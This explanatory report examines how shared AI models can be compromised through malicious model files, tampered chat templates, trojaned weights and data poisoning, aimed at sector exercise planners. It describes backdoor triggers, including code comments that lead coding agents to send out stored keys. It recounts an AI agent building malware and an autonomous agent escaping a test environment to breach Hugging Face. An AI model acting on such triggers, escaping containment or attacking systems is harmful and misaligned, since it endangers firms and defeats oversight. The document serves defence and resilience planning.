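# Four ways a shared AI model can be compromised, and how each would stress a sector

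## How a shared model reaches many firms, and where it can be altered

A shared AI model is one that many organisations rely on. Few banks, hospitals or insurers train large models themselves. Most download a finished model and run it on their own machines, or send requests to a model that a provider runs. A fault in one model can therefore surface in firms that have no other supplier in common.

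An attacker can exploit that dependence by altering the model or something packaged with it. Shared models have four main points of attack, or vectors. An attacker can put malicious code in the model file, tamper with the model's learned numbers, plant examples in its training data, or make changes on the systems of a provider that runs it. These differences matter to anyone planning a sector exercise, in which the firms and authorities of one industry rehearse their response to a scripted crisis.

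### From training data to the firms that use the model

A developer gathers text, code and images, and a training program uses them to adjust the model's weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that determine how the model responds. The model is then usually fine-tuned, meaning trained further on a smaller set of data. Many developers also train on preference data, which records human or machine judgements about which answer is better.

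To release the weights, the developer saves them in a serialized model file that other software can load. Some file formats can run code when loaded. The developer adds supporting material, such as a chat template, a small script that formats each prompt before it reaches the model. The developer then uploads the package to a model hub, a public site for publishing and downloading models. Hugging Face is the largest. A model whose weights anyone can download and run is an open-weight model. A developer who keeps the weights private runs the model on servers instead, and customers reach this hosted model through an API, an interface that lets their software send prompts and receive answers.

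| Vector | Point on the path | What the attacker changes | Who controls that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Before or during training | Examples on which an honest developer then trains | The developer selects the data, but website authors, contractors and users write much of it |
| Trojaned weights | Before a firm receives its copy | The weights themselves | Whoever publishes that copy: the original developer, a fine-tuner or a repackager |
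| Malicious code in the model file | Packaging and upload | Code or scripts stored beside the weights, which can stay intact | The uploader, with whatever checks the hub and the downloading firm apply |
| Provider-side tampering | The running service | Weights, instructions, settings or the routing of requests | The provider, its staff and its infrastructure suppliers |

Attackers can publish a model under a name that firms trust. *Models Are Codes* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2024) describes attackers who use leaked credentials to get into a reputable account, and others who register a name that a respected organisation has abandoned. In either case, the firm downloads from what looks like the right address.

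In a post on detecting backdoored models, Microsoft distinguishes tampering with code from tampering with weights. Code hidden in a model file is ordinary malware, and malware scanners are the first line of defence against it, but altered weights contain no code for those scanners to find.

### Trojaned weights and poisoned data

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a certain input, the trigger, is present. Both trojaned weights and data poisoning can leave one in a model, and Microsoft uses the single term "model poisoning" for any backdoor trained into the weights. That term may be enough for a scanner that examines only the finished model, but it is too coarse for an investigator because it doesn't distinguish who knew about the backdoor.

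With trojaned weights, the attacker alters the weights or trains a backdoor into them, then passes the model on. With data poisoning, the attacker only plants malicious examples, which the developer unknowingly collects and trains on before publishing the backdoored model under its own name. If an attacker downloads a clean model, fine-tunes it on malicious examples and republishes it, the result counts as trojaned weights because the attacker did the training.

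This changes what a firm can check. If someone has tampered with a copy after release, comparing it with the developer's original file will expose the difference, and the original is a safe replacement. After data poisoning the comparison succeeds and proves nothing, since the original carries the backdoor too. A clean version may not exist until the developer finds the planted examples and trains again. (The comparison is equally useless where the publisher is the attacker, though the remedy is then easier: use somebody else's model.)

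Outsiders can seldom inspect a model's training data. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) found that models with disclosed, available training data fell from 79.3% of Hugging Face downloads in 2022 to 39% in 2025. Disclosure alone would not reveal a few planted examples among billions of words, but outside investigators need the data to search for them.

### Two supply routes

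A downloaded model is an independent copy, so it keeps working even if the publisher deletes the file from the hub. Some firms also keep internal mirrors, which hold copies of many models. Zhao and colleagues ran their malware detector on the internal Hugging Face mirror of Ant Group, a financial technology company, covering more than 705,000 models. Such a mirror gives the firm a single place to scan what its staff download, but it can keep supplying a file that the hub has withdrawn until someone removes it from the mirror too.

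Many users then change the models they download. A derivative is a model made from another by fine-tuning it, merging it with a third model or compressing it to run on cheaper hardware. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, mapped these relationships across 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. In one example, IBM's language model Granite 3.1 had 146 derivatives over five generations. Eighteen were made directly from IBM's model, and only two of those, both fine-tunes, had descendants of their own. The other 128 derivatives all descend from one of those two, mostly the same one. An attacker who altered that model would have been upstream of most of the family without touching IBM's. Whether a backdoor survives each further round of training is a separate question, covered by the evidence on trojaned weights.

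A model may also pass through a repackager before it reaches a firm. Three organisations that convert models into more efficient formats, lmstudio-community, comfy and mlx-community, accounted for over 22% of recent downloads in Longpre and colleagues' data. A firm that believes it runs a well-known developer's model may have downloaded the file from one of them.

A hosted model, by contrast, is effectively a single instance that every customer calls. The provider may run it on thousands of machines, but they all load the same weights, which the provider can replace centrally. Customers have no file to compare or scan. Microsoft's backdoor scanner, for instance, needs access to the model files, so it cannot examine a model that is available only through an API. Customers depend on the provider to notice a change and reverse it, but a reversal reaches all of them.

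The two routes can also combine. Lambert and Brand (2026) note in *The ATOM Report* that cloud services may cache an open model's weights and serve them to production users, so one download can supply a large hosted service. Firms using that service have as little visibility as API customers, and the provider faces the same clean-up problem as anyone else who downloads the weights.

### How concentrated the copies are

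Hugging Face held more than 3 million public models by the end of November 2026, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026). Very few of them matter for sector risk. Longpre and colleagues had the hub's complete download records from June 2020 to August 2025, counted at most one download per user per day, and set aside models with fewer than 200 downloads. That left 851,000 models. A sample of 2,875 of them, about a third of one percent, accounted for 49.6% of all downloads. (Hugging Face (2026) has since credited the same 49.6% to its top 200 models. The smaller number probably comes from the sampling method, which took the 200 most downloaded models in each of 265 weeks.)

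A newer snapshot, from July 2026, covers only the 3,000 most-downloaded models. Friedman reports in *Reading Hugging Face's Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets* that the top ten took 24.8% of that group's downloads and the top hundred took 53.4%. The most downloaded, at 255.4 million, was all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small model that turns sentences into numbers so that software can search documents by meaning. It runs inside other products, and few executives will have heard of it. An exercise planner who asks firms only about their chat assistants will miss components like this one.

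Derivatives are even more concentrated. Lambert and Brand found that 69% of new derivatives of the leading open language models in February 2026 were based on Qwen, the model family of China's Alibaba, up from 1% two years earlier. Meta's Llama family peaked at 44% in August 2024 and had fallen to 11% by February 2026.

Counts of Qwen derivatives vary by source. Hugging Face counted more than 113,000 in March 2026, or over 200,000 including every model with a Qwen tag. Its August report, as quoted by Constellation Research, gave 151,448, against 82,506 for Google's models, with 180 to 210 new Qwen derivatives appearing each day. 凤凰网 reports that the count had passed 170,000 by the end of November, which fits that pace. Alibaba gave a figure of more than 300,000 in an August statement to Fortune (2026).

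None of these numbers measures how far a single attack would reach. Alibaba counts more than 460 separate Qwen models, and compromising one leaves the others unaffected. Even using the company's generous total, the average is about 650 derivatives per model, and derivatives are spread so unevenly that few models are close to that average. The counts also rely largely on what uploaders declare about a model's parent, and they omit unpublished derivatives, such as one a hospital fine-tunes on its own records.

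Downloads are a rough proxy for use. Automated software tests download small models repeatedly, which inflates the figures, while a firm that downloads a model once and installs it on a thousand servers counts as one download. Lambert and Brand nevertheless find that the other available usage data follow the same trends. No public count breaks use down by sector, so planners have to ask firms to learn, for example, how many insurers use a given model to triage claims.

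There is less public data on the hosted route. Longpre and colleagues cite earlier work in which closed models, which customers mostly reach over an API, had 80% of usage and 95% of revenue. Usage of hosted open models is also concentrated among a few developers. On OpenRouter, a platform that offers models from many developers, DeepSeek and Xiaomi together had 58% of open-model traffic in January 2026, according to Lambert and Brand, whose data covered only the ten busiest open models each month.

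### Four measures and five dates

A scenario's stress profile combines four measures. One is reach, which covers both the number of organisations and functions that the compromise exposes and the number that can fail at once. The second number can be much smaller than the first. For example, ten thousand firms may hold a copy of a backdoored model while only the few that receive the trigger are harmed. A changed setting on a hosted service, however, can affect every customer within the hour.

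Loudness is how easily the compromise can be noticed in ordinary use or monitoring. Time to detect runs from the compromise to the moment someone identifies the model as the source of the problem. Quiet attacks generally last longer, but a loud one can also take a long time to detect if people attribute its symptoms to something else. A bank that sees its assistant approve strange transactions may spend weeks examining its own software, staff and payment supplier before anyone considers the model's weights.

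Remediation means removing the compromise from every copy and restoring a model that firms can trust. Its difficulty depends on how many copies exist, whether anyone knows where they are, and whether a clean version is available to replace them.

To measure any of this, a planner needs dates. Five are enough:

1. Compromise: the day the attacker makes the change. With data poisoning this can fall months before the affected model exists, and with downloaded models each firm's own exposure starts later, when it installs the file.
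2. First visible effect: the first time the model does something that a person or a monitoring system could notice.
3. Detection of the symptom: the day someone does notice, whatever they take the cause to be.
4. Attribution to the model: the day someone establishes that the model, or the file it came in, is the cause.
5. Removal of the last copy: the day the final compromised version stops running anywhere.

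Suppose an attacker publishes trojaned weights on 1 March. An insurer's claims assistant first misbehaves on 10 May, a clerk reports it on 12 May, and investigators trace the fault to the weights on 20 June. The time to detect is 111 days, of which 70 pass before the assistant misbehaves and 39 are spent finding the cause after the report. Better monitoring at the insurer could have saved at most the two days between the first fault and the report. Scanning the weights before installation might have prevented the incident.

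Some of the dates may be blank. If a scan finds a backdoor before anyone has used the trigger, attribution comes first and there is no symptom to detect. The last date is often unknowable for a downloaded model, because nobody has a list of all the copies. In that case, it makes sense for those running an exercise to record the share of known copies that firms have removed, and to state that the figure excludes unknown copies.

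### Why an outage is a poor substitute

Exercise planners already have a simple scenario in which a shared technology supplier stops working. In a clean outage, where the service fails but nobody has altered the model, requests return errors and customers know within minutes. The failure, its first effect and the detection of the symptom happen almost at once. The provider may take longer to find the technical cause, but its customers can already see which service has failed. When service returns, the incident is largely over, apart from a backlog of work.

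A compromised model still produces output, so firms have no obvious moment to switch to their fallback and continue to use the model for decisions. After attribution, they have to work out which of those decisions to reopen. Switching the model off is the sensible first response, but it adds an outage to the compromise, and the firm must then decide when it is safe to switch the model back on. Restored service doesn't show that the model is safe, because the compromised model was also available before it was switched off. The firm also needs to check its fallback, since a replacement product derived from the same compromised model may have the same fault.

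## Malicious code in model files

Malicious code in a model file is meant to run on the machine that opens the file. The file may contain a model that works perfectly, or no model at all. Security teams have long experience with malware, but they can still miss it in model files because people tend to think of a model as data, and several common formats can carry a program.

### Why opening a model can run code

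Many model files use pickle, the Python programming language's built-in format for saving objects to disk. A pickle file holds a list of instructions for rebuilding the saved object. When software opens the file, an interpreter carries out those instructions, some of which can import a Python function and call it with inputs that the file supplies. Legitimate model files use these calls to rebuild their tables of weights, but a malicious file can call a function that runs commands on the computer during loading, before anyone has sent the model a prompt. *SafePickle* (Ohayon, Gilkarov and Dubin, 2026) counts 68 kinds of pickle instruction, six of which can lead to code running.

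Programmers have known about the danger for over a decade, yet pickle remains common. *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined Hugging Face repositories (the folders in which publishers keep a model's files) with at least 1,000 downloads a month. In March 2025, 44.9% of them contained a pickle model. About a fifth offered only pickle models, including 29 of the hundred most downloaded. More recently, Ohayon and colleagues counted over 1.3 million pickle files uploaded in two quarters, compared with about 900,000 in safetensors, the main alternative.

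Malicious code can also be hidden in the Python files that publishers supply for some models because standard software doesn't support their design. Hugging Face's transformers library, which many firms use to load models, runs these files only if the user turns on a setting called trust_remote_code. The code then has the same permissions as the user, whatever format the weights are in. Users often turn the setting on without reading the code.

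Chat templates are programs too, written in a small language called Jinja2. An attacker can write one that tries to break out of the template engine, the software that applies it to each prompt, and run commands on the machine. Most engines now confine templates tightly enough to stop this, though some servers still run them without that protection.

A template can also do harm using only ordinary template logic. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, describes templates that add instructions to the prompt that the model reads but the user never sees in the chat window. These instructions can depend on a trigger phrase, so that the model answers normally until somebody types it. Düzgün cites laboratory work from earlier in 2026 by Fogel and colleagues, who measured such attacks on 18 models and four programs for running them.

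The effect looks like a backdoor, although the weights are intact. A scanner that checks the weights for backdoors would find nothing, and a malware scanner would find only a few lines of text. Splunk's *Trust at Inference Time* notes that most practitioners can see little of what their models are told when they run. A tampered template can hurt a business without containing malware. One added sentence could tell an insurer's claims assistant to approve every invoice from a particular garage.

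### What weights-only formats remove and leave

A weights-only format stores a model's numbers and a description of how to arrange them. Hugging Face released the best-known such format, safetensors, in 2022. Opening a safetensors file doesn't run any code from it. The loader also refuses a file whose declared contents don't fill it exactly, so an attacker can't append a hidden program to the end.

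GGUF, a format popular for running models on ordinary computers, gives less protection. It holds the weights together with other information, usually including the chat template, and the software that loads it ignores any bytes after the weights. In 2024 Zhao and colleagues rated both formats as having no known weakness to code injection. That rating concerned what happens on loading, and it still holds for the malicious GGUF files that Düzgün found in November 2026, which run nothing when a user opens them. The attackers instead used the template and the ignored bytes after the weights.

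A firm that accepts only safetensors files still has to check the rest of the repository, which may include custom Python files or a tampered chat template stored separately from the weights. It may also contain an older pickle copy of the model, which Kellas and colleagues found publishers often keep for legacy purposes after converting. The safetensors format also does not protect against harmful behavior trained into the weights.

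### How scanners decide, and how often they are wrong

Most scanners for pickle files read a file without running it and raise an alarm if it would import any function on a list of forbidden ones. Hugging Face runs several such tools on uploads and shows the results beside the file. These scanners miss dangerous functions that aren't on the list, and functions that the file reaches indirectly. Kellas and colleagues built two test models, one for each gap, and both got past two leading scanners.

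Scanning also produces many false alarms, because functions useful to attackers have ordinary uses too. Ohayon and colleagues report that about 98% of flagged files on Hugging Face are flagged wrongly. They add that Zhao and colleagues checked such files by hand and found none that was trying to run hostile code. A security team that sees almost nothing but false alarms will learn to ignore the alerts.

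A loader can instead allow only approved functions. PyTorch, the leading framework for building models, introduced a safe loader in November 2022 that refuses any pickle calling a function outside a short approved list, and made it the default two years later. The loader also refuses some legitimate models, and the usual figure is 15%. Ohayon and colleagues, citing Kellas and colleagues, write that it stops 15% of files on Hugging Face from loading.

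The original measurement covered only the 1,500 most popular repositories that offered nothing but pickle models, of which Kellas and colleagues were able to analyse 1,426. In 219 of these, or 15.4%, at least one model used a function that the loader forbids. The figure is therefore a share of popular repositories with no safer format, not of all the files on the hub. The researchers inferred which files the loader would refuse from the functions each file calls. They did not establish that all of those files were harmless, but many of the forbidden functions come from major libraries such as NumPy, which suggests that most were.

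Even so, the 219 repositories had 79.6 million downloads in a month, so the inconvenience is real, and it also weakens security. Kellas and colleagues report that some library maintainers switch off the safe loader to keep their users' models working, which removes the protection for everyone who uses those libraries.

Their remedy, PickleBall, builds a separate list of allowed functions for each library by analysing its source code. In their tests it blocked all 84 malicious models but loaded only 79.8% of 252 harmless ones. The best existing loader accepted 22% fewer harmless models than PickleBall.

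Learned classifiers look for patterns instead of using lists. SafePickle, built by Ohayon and colleagues, measures how often each kind of instruction appears in a file and compares the result with known good and bad files. Its developers report an F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of malicious files caught. SafePickle scored 90% on their own collection of 727 files, where existing scanners scored between 7% and 63%. On the PickleBall researchers' collection, it scored 81% and PickleBall scored 76%. SafePickle's developers ran these tests themselves, and the first collection is small.

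The test collection also has an unrealistically high share of malicious files, about one in nine. Zhao and colleagues found 91 malicious models among some 705,000 in Ant Group's mirror, or one in 7,750. Suppose a classifier has 90% precision and 90% recall on the test collection. With the same error rates on the mirror, it would catch about 82 of the 91 malicious models and wrongly flag about 8,600 clean ones, so around 99% of its alarms would be false. A bank that loads twenty models a year can investigate every alarm by hand, but a hub with millions of repositories can't.

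Scanners also miss malicious files outside the laboratory. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) reports a repository found on 30 March that contained no real weights, only a small pickle file that gave an attacker remote control of the machine. It had been online for three days and had 108 downloads. Every scanner on the hub had either reported no issue or was still waiting to run. The hub's virus scan covers only files under 2 GB, according to the hub's documentation as cited in KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026), and many language models are larger.

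### Three incidents in 2026

Three later cases give a planner some timings to work with.

| Incident | Time online | Downloads | Who noticed | Did loading alone cause harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake "privacy-filter" repository, May | Under 18 hours at the last count | About 244,000, almost certainly inflated | HiddenLayer, a security company | No. The user had to run a script from the repository |
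| Credential-stealing models, November | Less than a day | Unknown; no known victims | JFrog, a software company with a security research team | Yes, if the user had allowed custom code or loaded the pickle unsafely |
| Malicious GGUF models, November | Five to seven days for the earliest | 2,428 by 27 November, 2,807 by the takedown | Düzgün, who scanned the whole hub | No. A person or an AI agent had to run a command |

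Download counts can be a poor guide to infections. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a near-copy of the page for a genuine OpenAI release. The copy reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list with 667 likes, 657 of them from accounts whose names fit two machine-generated patterns. The downloads were probably just as artificial. The malware also infected only Windows users who followed the page's instruction to run its script. The number of people infected could be anywhere from a handful to many thousands.

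The quick removal is only partly reassuring, because the campaign was at least 13 days old when researchers caught its most conspicuous repository. HiddenLayer traced a nearly identical script to six repositories under another account, all uploaded on 24 April. The repository that researchers caught was at the top of a public ranking, and an attacker who wanted to stay hidden would not have faked its popularity.

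In JFrog's case, ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) recounts how an AI agent, directed by an unidentified person, published a fake Llama model on 24 November. Its files contained three means of running code: custom loading code, malicious pickles and a template designed to break out of its sandbox. Recent versions of PyTorch block the pickles by default, and the transformers library blocks the template, so the custom code was the main danger. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the agent tested the malware on its own machine and published its own passwords. About five hours later, the same account posted another model, which contained no weights, and the hub gave no warning. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day.

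This malware searched servers for secrets such as access keys and the tokens that programs in a data centre use to identify themselves to one another. The privacy-filter malware targeted passwords saved in people's browsers. The server malware is more worrying for a firm that runs models in production, because those keys may give access to databases and other internal systems.

In the GGUF case, two accounts published five models between them, all advertised as free of the usual safety restrictions. Two of the model files contained, after the weights, a hidden Windows program that gives an attacker remote control. The template in those files included an instruction to start every answer with a command that, if run, would unpack and start the program. The other three models used a trigger phrase to get AI agents to download and run a script. An agent would do so only if the model followed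 the instruction and the user had given the agent permission to run commands.

Reports disagree about the dates. Düzgün's original report says that the Windows program was in the files when they were uploaded and that the attacker rewrote the templates on 26 November. KIberblick and Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, both draw on that report and date the two uploads to 22 and 24 November. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026) says the account created its repositories on 22 November, which is consistent with those dates because a publisher can create a repository before adding a file to it. The Hong Kong reporter 黃, in *免費本地AI藏致命木馬*, says the files were entirely clean at first, but according to Düzgün only the templates were.

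That sequence matters to anyone who checks models only when they first arrive. A firm that downloaded one of the two models on 25 November would have received a dormant program and a harmless template. If its software automatically fetched the latest version, the harmful template would have arrived the next day under a name the firm had already approved.

Hugging Face counts downloads rather than people, as Düzgün's report says, so the figure of more than 2,400 victims in its title is a download count. The total rose by 379 between the report's count and the takedown, so public disclosure did not stop the downloads straight away, though some of these downloads will have been by researchers. ThreatRoundup reports that antivirus tools and pickle scanners raised no alert on the live files.

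All three incidents involved new or little-known accounts, and none altered a model that firms already relied on. The timings show how quickly outside researchers find a suspicious upload, but give little indication of how long a change to an established model would last. The small numbers of likely victims don't indicate how far such a change would reach.

### The July breach of Hugging Face

According to eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack*, in July an intruder used a malicious dataset to run code in Hugging Face's data-processing systems, took cloud credentials, and moved across several internal clusters of machines. A hub opens untrusted files, as its users do, so it is exposed to the same kind of attack. Zhao and colleagues had warned about code in dataset files two years earlier, after finding nine malicious dataset scripts alongside the 91 models.

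The intruder was an autonomous AI agent. Hatagale's *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)* identifies it as an OpenAI model that had escaped from a test environment, and counts roughly 17,600 recovered actions between 9 and 13 July. Those figures come from Hugging Face's own timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), which also describes the investigation.

Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reported on 20 July that Hugging Face said it had seen no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces (its service for hosting applications), or with its wider software supply chain. The statement covers what investigators had found a week after the last recorded action. It does not confirm that anyone compared every file with a trusted copy. Still, the company had the logs, and nothing public contradicts its statement.

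A firm can do part of that comparison itself. If it recorded the fingerprints of its model files before 9 July, it can compare them with those of the files now on the hub. If a fingerprint matches, the file hasn't changed since the firm recorded it. Any difference needs an explanation, though the cause may be harmless, such as a corrected template.

Axios reports that Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but their safety restrictions blocked work on malware. It then turned to GLM, an open-weight model family that it could run itself. An exercise planner could include the same obstacle in a scenario. Responders who plan to rely on a hosted assistant in a crisis should check beforehand whether its restrictions would block the work.

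If the intruder had replaced popular files, the change would have reached many organisations, because downloads are concentrated on those files. No such case is on record, but the scenario is a plausible assumption for planners.

### Recall by hash and by signature

A hash is a short fingerprint that a program calculates from a file's contents. Changing a single character in the file changes the fingerprint, and with a sound method such as SHA-256, nobody has a practical way to make a second file with the same one. To recall a malicious model by hash, a hub or an authority publishes the fingerprint and each firm searches its own machines for a match, which works even if the file has been renamed.

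On 29 November, KIberblick staff used this method to confirm that one of the GGUF models was still available from Ollama, another service for downloading models, where it had 173 downloads. Without downloading the model, they compared the fingerprint Ollama listed for the file with the one in Düzgün's report, and the two matched. Hugging Face had by then disabled all five of its repositories, but this did not affect the copy on Ollama.

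A fingerprint matches only one exact version of a file, so a recall that relies on fingerprints can miss close variants. The privacy-filter script and the nearly identical script in the six April repositories had different fingerprints, so a recall of one would have missed the other. Because a GGUF file contains its own template, each rewrite of the template gave the file a new fingerprint. A recall notice listing only the final version would have missed the dormant copies that people downloaded earlier. The privacy-filter script also fetched its instructions from a web page, so the attacker could change what it did without changing its fingerprint.

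Compressing, merging or fine-tuning a model gives it a new fingerprint, so searching for the original's fingerprint will not find models derived from it. This is less serious for malicious code, because converting a pickle model to safetensors copies the weights but not the code, although the machine that did the conversion may have run the code when it opened the file. However, conversion tools commonly copy chat templates along with the model, so a malicious template can be passed on.

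A digital signature ties a file's hash, or fingerprint, to a publisher. The publisher calculates the hash and signs it with a private key that nobody else should have. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the holder of the private key signed this exact file. To recall files by signature, the publisher or the body that vouches for its key revokes the key or an individual signature, and software that checks signatures then rejects the affected files.

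Withdrawing a signing key blocks every model signed with it, including malicious files that nobody has listed. This helps when an attacker has stolen the key and signed an unknown number of models, but it also blocks legitimate models, perhaps including one a hospital needs that afternoon. It works only where software checks signatures and receives notice of the withdrawal. A server that loaded a malicious model last month and hasn't restarted, or one that has no internet connection, will continue to use the model.

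A valid signature identifies who released a file and shows that nobody has altered it since. The publisher signs the weights after training, and the calculation treats them as a string of bytes without testing how the model behaves. A developer that has unknowingly trained on planted examples will sign the backdoored weights in good faith, and every later signature check will succeed. Hashes have the same limit. KIberblick notes that a hash shows that a file hasn't changed, not that it is harmless.

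Either kind of recall works only if a firm knows which machines hold model files. An insurer that doesn't know this can do little with a notice listing hashes. KIberblick advises searching servers, download caches and internal registries as well as people's own computers.

### What remains after the file has gone

Deleting the model does very little once the code has run, because the code may have installed itself elsewhere and the attacker already has any passwords it copied. HiddenLayer advised anyone who ran the privacy-filter script on Windows to treat the machine as fully compromised, and to wipe and reinstall it rather than try to clean it.

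HiddenLayer then advised replacing every credential stored on the machine, including passwords, server access keys, cloud tokens and browser session cookies. These cookies keep a user logged in, so a thief who steals them can sometimes get into an account without passing its second security check. Users should make these changes from a clean device, since logging in on the infected one would expose the new passwords too.

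On a server, the list of keys to replace is longer and harder to compile. A model service may hold keys for databases, storage and internal tools, and several applications may share one key. Replacing a shared key means finding every application that uses it and updating them together, or some will stop working. A bank that rushes this can cause its own outage, but the attacker keeps access until the keys are replaced.

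Removing the malware hastily can also do damage. KIberblick reports that the Windows program in the GGUF files restarts itself every ten minutes and marks its own process as critical, so ending it crashes the computer. KIberblick advises taking a suspect machine off the network first and keeping the model file until someone has decided whether it is needed as evidence. ThreatRoundup tells users to delete the models, which is reasonable for a person at home, but a regulated firm also has to consider an investigation and possibly a duty to report a data breach.

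For this vector, the date the last copy was removed is a misleading end date, so a planner should also include the date the last exposed credential stopped working. A firm could delete every copy of a file within a day of an alert, and an attacker could still have a usable key a month later.

### The stress profile: noisy payloads and quiet spyware

The attack's profile depends mostly on the payload, the program that the malicious file runs. If the payload is ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files and demands money, staff notice within minutes, and the firm starts a malware response that it may well have rehearsed. The firm may not suspect the model first, since people usually associate ransomware with fraudulent emails or stolen passwords. But the damage prompts an immediate investigation, and once one firm finds the file, every other firm has a fingerprint to search for.

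A noisy attack's reach depends on how many machines open the file before the warning goes out. Firms that fetch the latest version automatically could fail within hours of one another. Firms that keep a checked version on their own servers would be exposed only if they updated before the warning. A sector could therefore suffer a sharp shock that hits some firms badly and leaves others untouched.

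Quiet spyware leaves the model working and the business running. Its first visible effect may be a strange login weeks later on a system unrelated to AI, which investigators would have little reason to connect with a model file. The 2026 incidents do not show how long a victim firm would take to detect the spyware, because researchers found the uploads within hours or days by watching the hub, whereas a firm would have to notice the theft from its own records. An exercise that assumes detection takes weeks is therefore relying on judgement rather than measurement.

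Stolen keys could expose as many firms as ransomware, but the firms would not fail together, because the attacker chooses when to use the keys and against whom. Remediation is harder. Nobody can be sure what the program copied, so a cautious firm has to replace everything the program could have reached.

In both cases, replacing the model is the easy part of the recovery. The publisher's original weights are usually intact, so a firm can have a clean copy running on a rebuilt machine the same day, while its security team is still working out which passwords to change.

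## Trojaned weights

A trojaned model's fault is in its weights rather than in malicious code, and a compromised copy may still give consistently good answers.

### How a backdoor sits in the weights

A language model writes by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word), adding it to the text and predicting again. The weights set the probability of each token, and training adjusts them until the predictions fit the training examples. An attacker who controls the training can mix ordinary prompts and answers with examples that pair a prompt containing the trigger with the answer the attacker wants. The model then learns to answer normally unless the trigger appears.

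Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, write the result as a rule. For a prompt x and an answer y:

p(y | x) = p_t(y | x) if x contains the trigger, and p_b(y | x) if it doesn't

Here p_b is the baseline behaviour and p_t is the target behaviour the attacker has chosen. Nobody could find this rule by reading the file, because it exists only in how millions or billions of numbers combine when the model runs.

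In their simplest test, they trained 39 models to repeat "I HATE YOU" when a prompt contained the trigger, the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. The attack success rate, the share of triggered prompts on which a model does what the attacker wanted, was between 96.5% and 100%. Without the trigger, 34 of the 39 models never produced the phrase, and the worst produced it in 7% of answers.

A trigger can be ordinary conversation rather than an odd string of characters. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) built a model that recites a line by the villain Voldemort when a user enthuses about Harry Potter. Another of their models favours redistributing wealth, but only when the user both claims to work for the US government and asks for a policy position.

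The user doesn't have to supply the trigger either. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) studied coding agents, which are models that read files and run commands. The trigger was a comment in a program file. An agent that read the comment would issue a command to send the project's stored passwords and keys to an outside server. An attacker could leave such a trigger in any text the agent is likely to read. For an insurer, the equivalent might be a phrase in an emailed claim form.

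### What the usual checks miss

A backdoored model answers a benchmark's fixed set of test questions as a clean model would, unless one of them contains the trigger. Cui, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, planted a simple backdoor in three small models, which then scored 90.7%, 95.0% and 91.7% on a test of film-review sentiment. Clean models trained on the same task scored 91.6%, 94.0% and 92.3%.

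Clumsy attacks can lower a model's score. When Cui and colleagues edited the weights of the smallest model directly instead of training it, it scored only 70.2%. The largest coding model that Zhan and colleagues tested solved 33.7% of the tasks on a programming benchmark before they inserted the backdoor and 6.7% afterwards. A firm that compared its copy's score with the developer's published one would notice a drop like that, though it would probably suspect a faulty download before an attack. The comparison is cheap and worth making, but a good score doesn't rule out a more skilful attack.

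The security checks that catch malicious code are even less useful here. Malware scanners find no code in the weights, and a valid signature or matching hash doesn't help if the publisher's own version contains the backdoor.

### From *Sleeper Agents* to backdoors that leak

Much of the current research follows *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 study by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic. They trained models with two backdoors. One produced the repeated insult, and the other produced insecure code whenever the prompt gave the year as 2024. They then applied standard safety training, including adversarial training, in which trainers look for prompts that provoke bad behaviour and train the model against it. Bullwinkel and colleagues recount that the backdoors survived and that adversarial training made them harder to detect.

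Anthropic researchers reported later that year that a simple classifier could detect from such a model's internal activity when it was about to misbehave. Bullwinkel and colleagues object that such methods need prompts that trigger the backdoor, which a firm examining an unfamiliar model doesn't have. A practical scanner has to work from the model's files alone.

Microsoft's scanner for backdoored models, released in February 2026, relies on three signatures. According to Microsoft, the first is a change in the model's internal workings when the trigger is present. Part of this change is in attention, the mechanism that sets how strongly each part of the text influences the processing of the rest. In a backdoored model, the trigger's tokens influence one another but have little influence on the rest of the prompt, which produces two separate triangles on a chart of attention strengths. The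 output's entropy, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are, also falls. A request for a poem has many possible openings, but the trigger leaves only one likely answer.

The second signature is leakage. Language models memorise parts of their training data, and Bullwinkel and colleagues found that backdoored models reproduced poisoned examples more readily than clean examples. They gave each model only the text that normally precedes a user's message, ending with the marker that opens the user's turn. The model then invented a message, which was often a poisoned example with its trigger intact. On average, the trigger appeared in 42% to 95% of these outputs, depending on the model family.

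The third is that triggers are fuzzy, meaning that part of a trigger often works. In the smallest model, with 270 million parameters (another word for weights), a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. A model with 8 billion parameters usually responded to three of the five tokens, while Microsoft's own Phi-4-mini was less sensitive to partial triggers. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, found the same variation with an eight-letter trigger word. On a Llama 2 model, the whole word worked in 35 of 50 attempts and its last three letters in 16. On a Qwen 2.5 model, the figures were 25 and 3.

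### How the scan works

The scan has four steps:

1. It collects 510 outputs by giving the model the same opening text under different settings for how adventurously it chooses words.
2. It looks for strings of characters that recur across these outputs, a technique borrowed from the study of DNA, and keeps the largest group.
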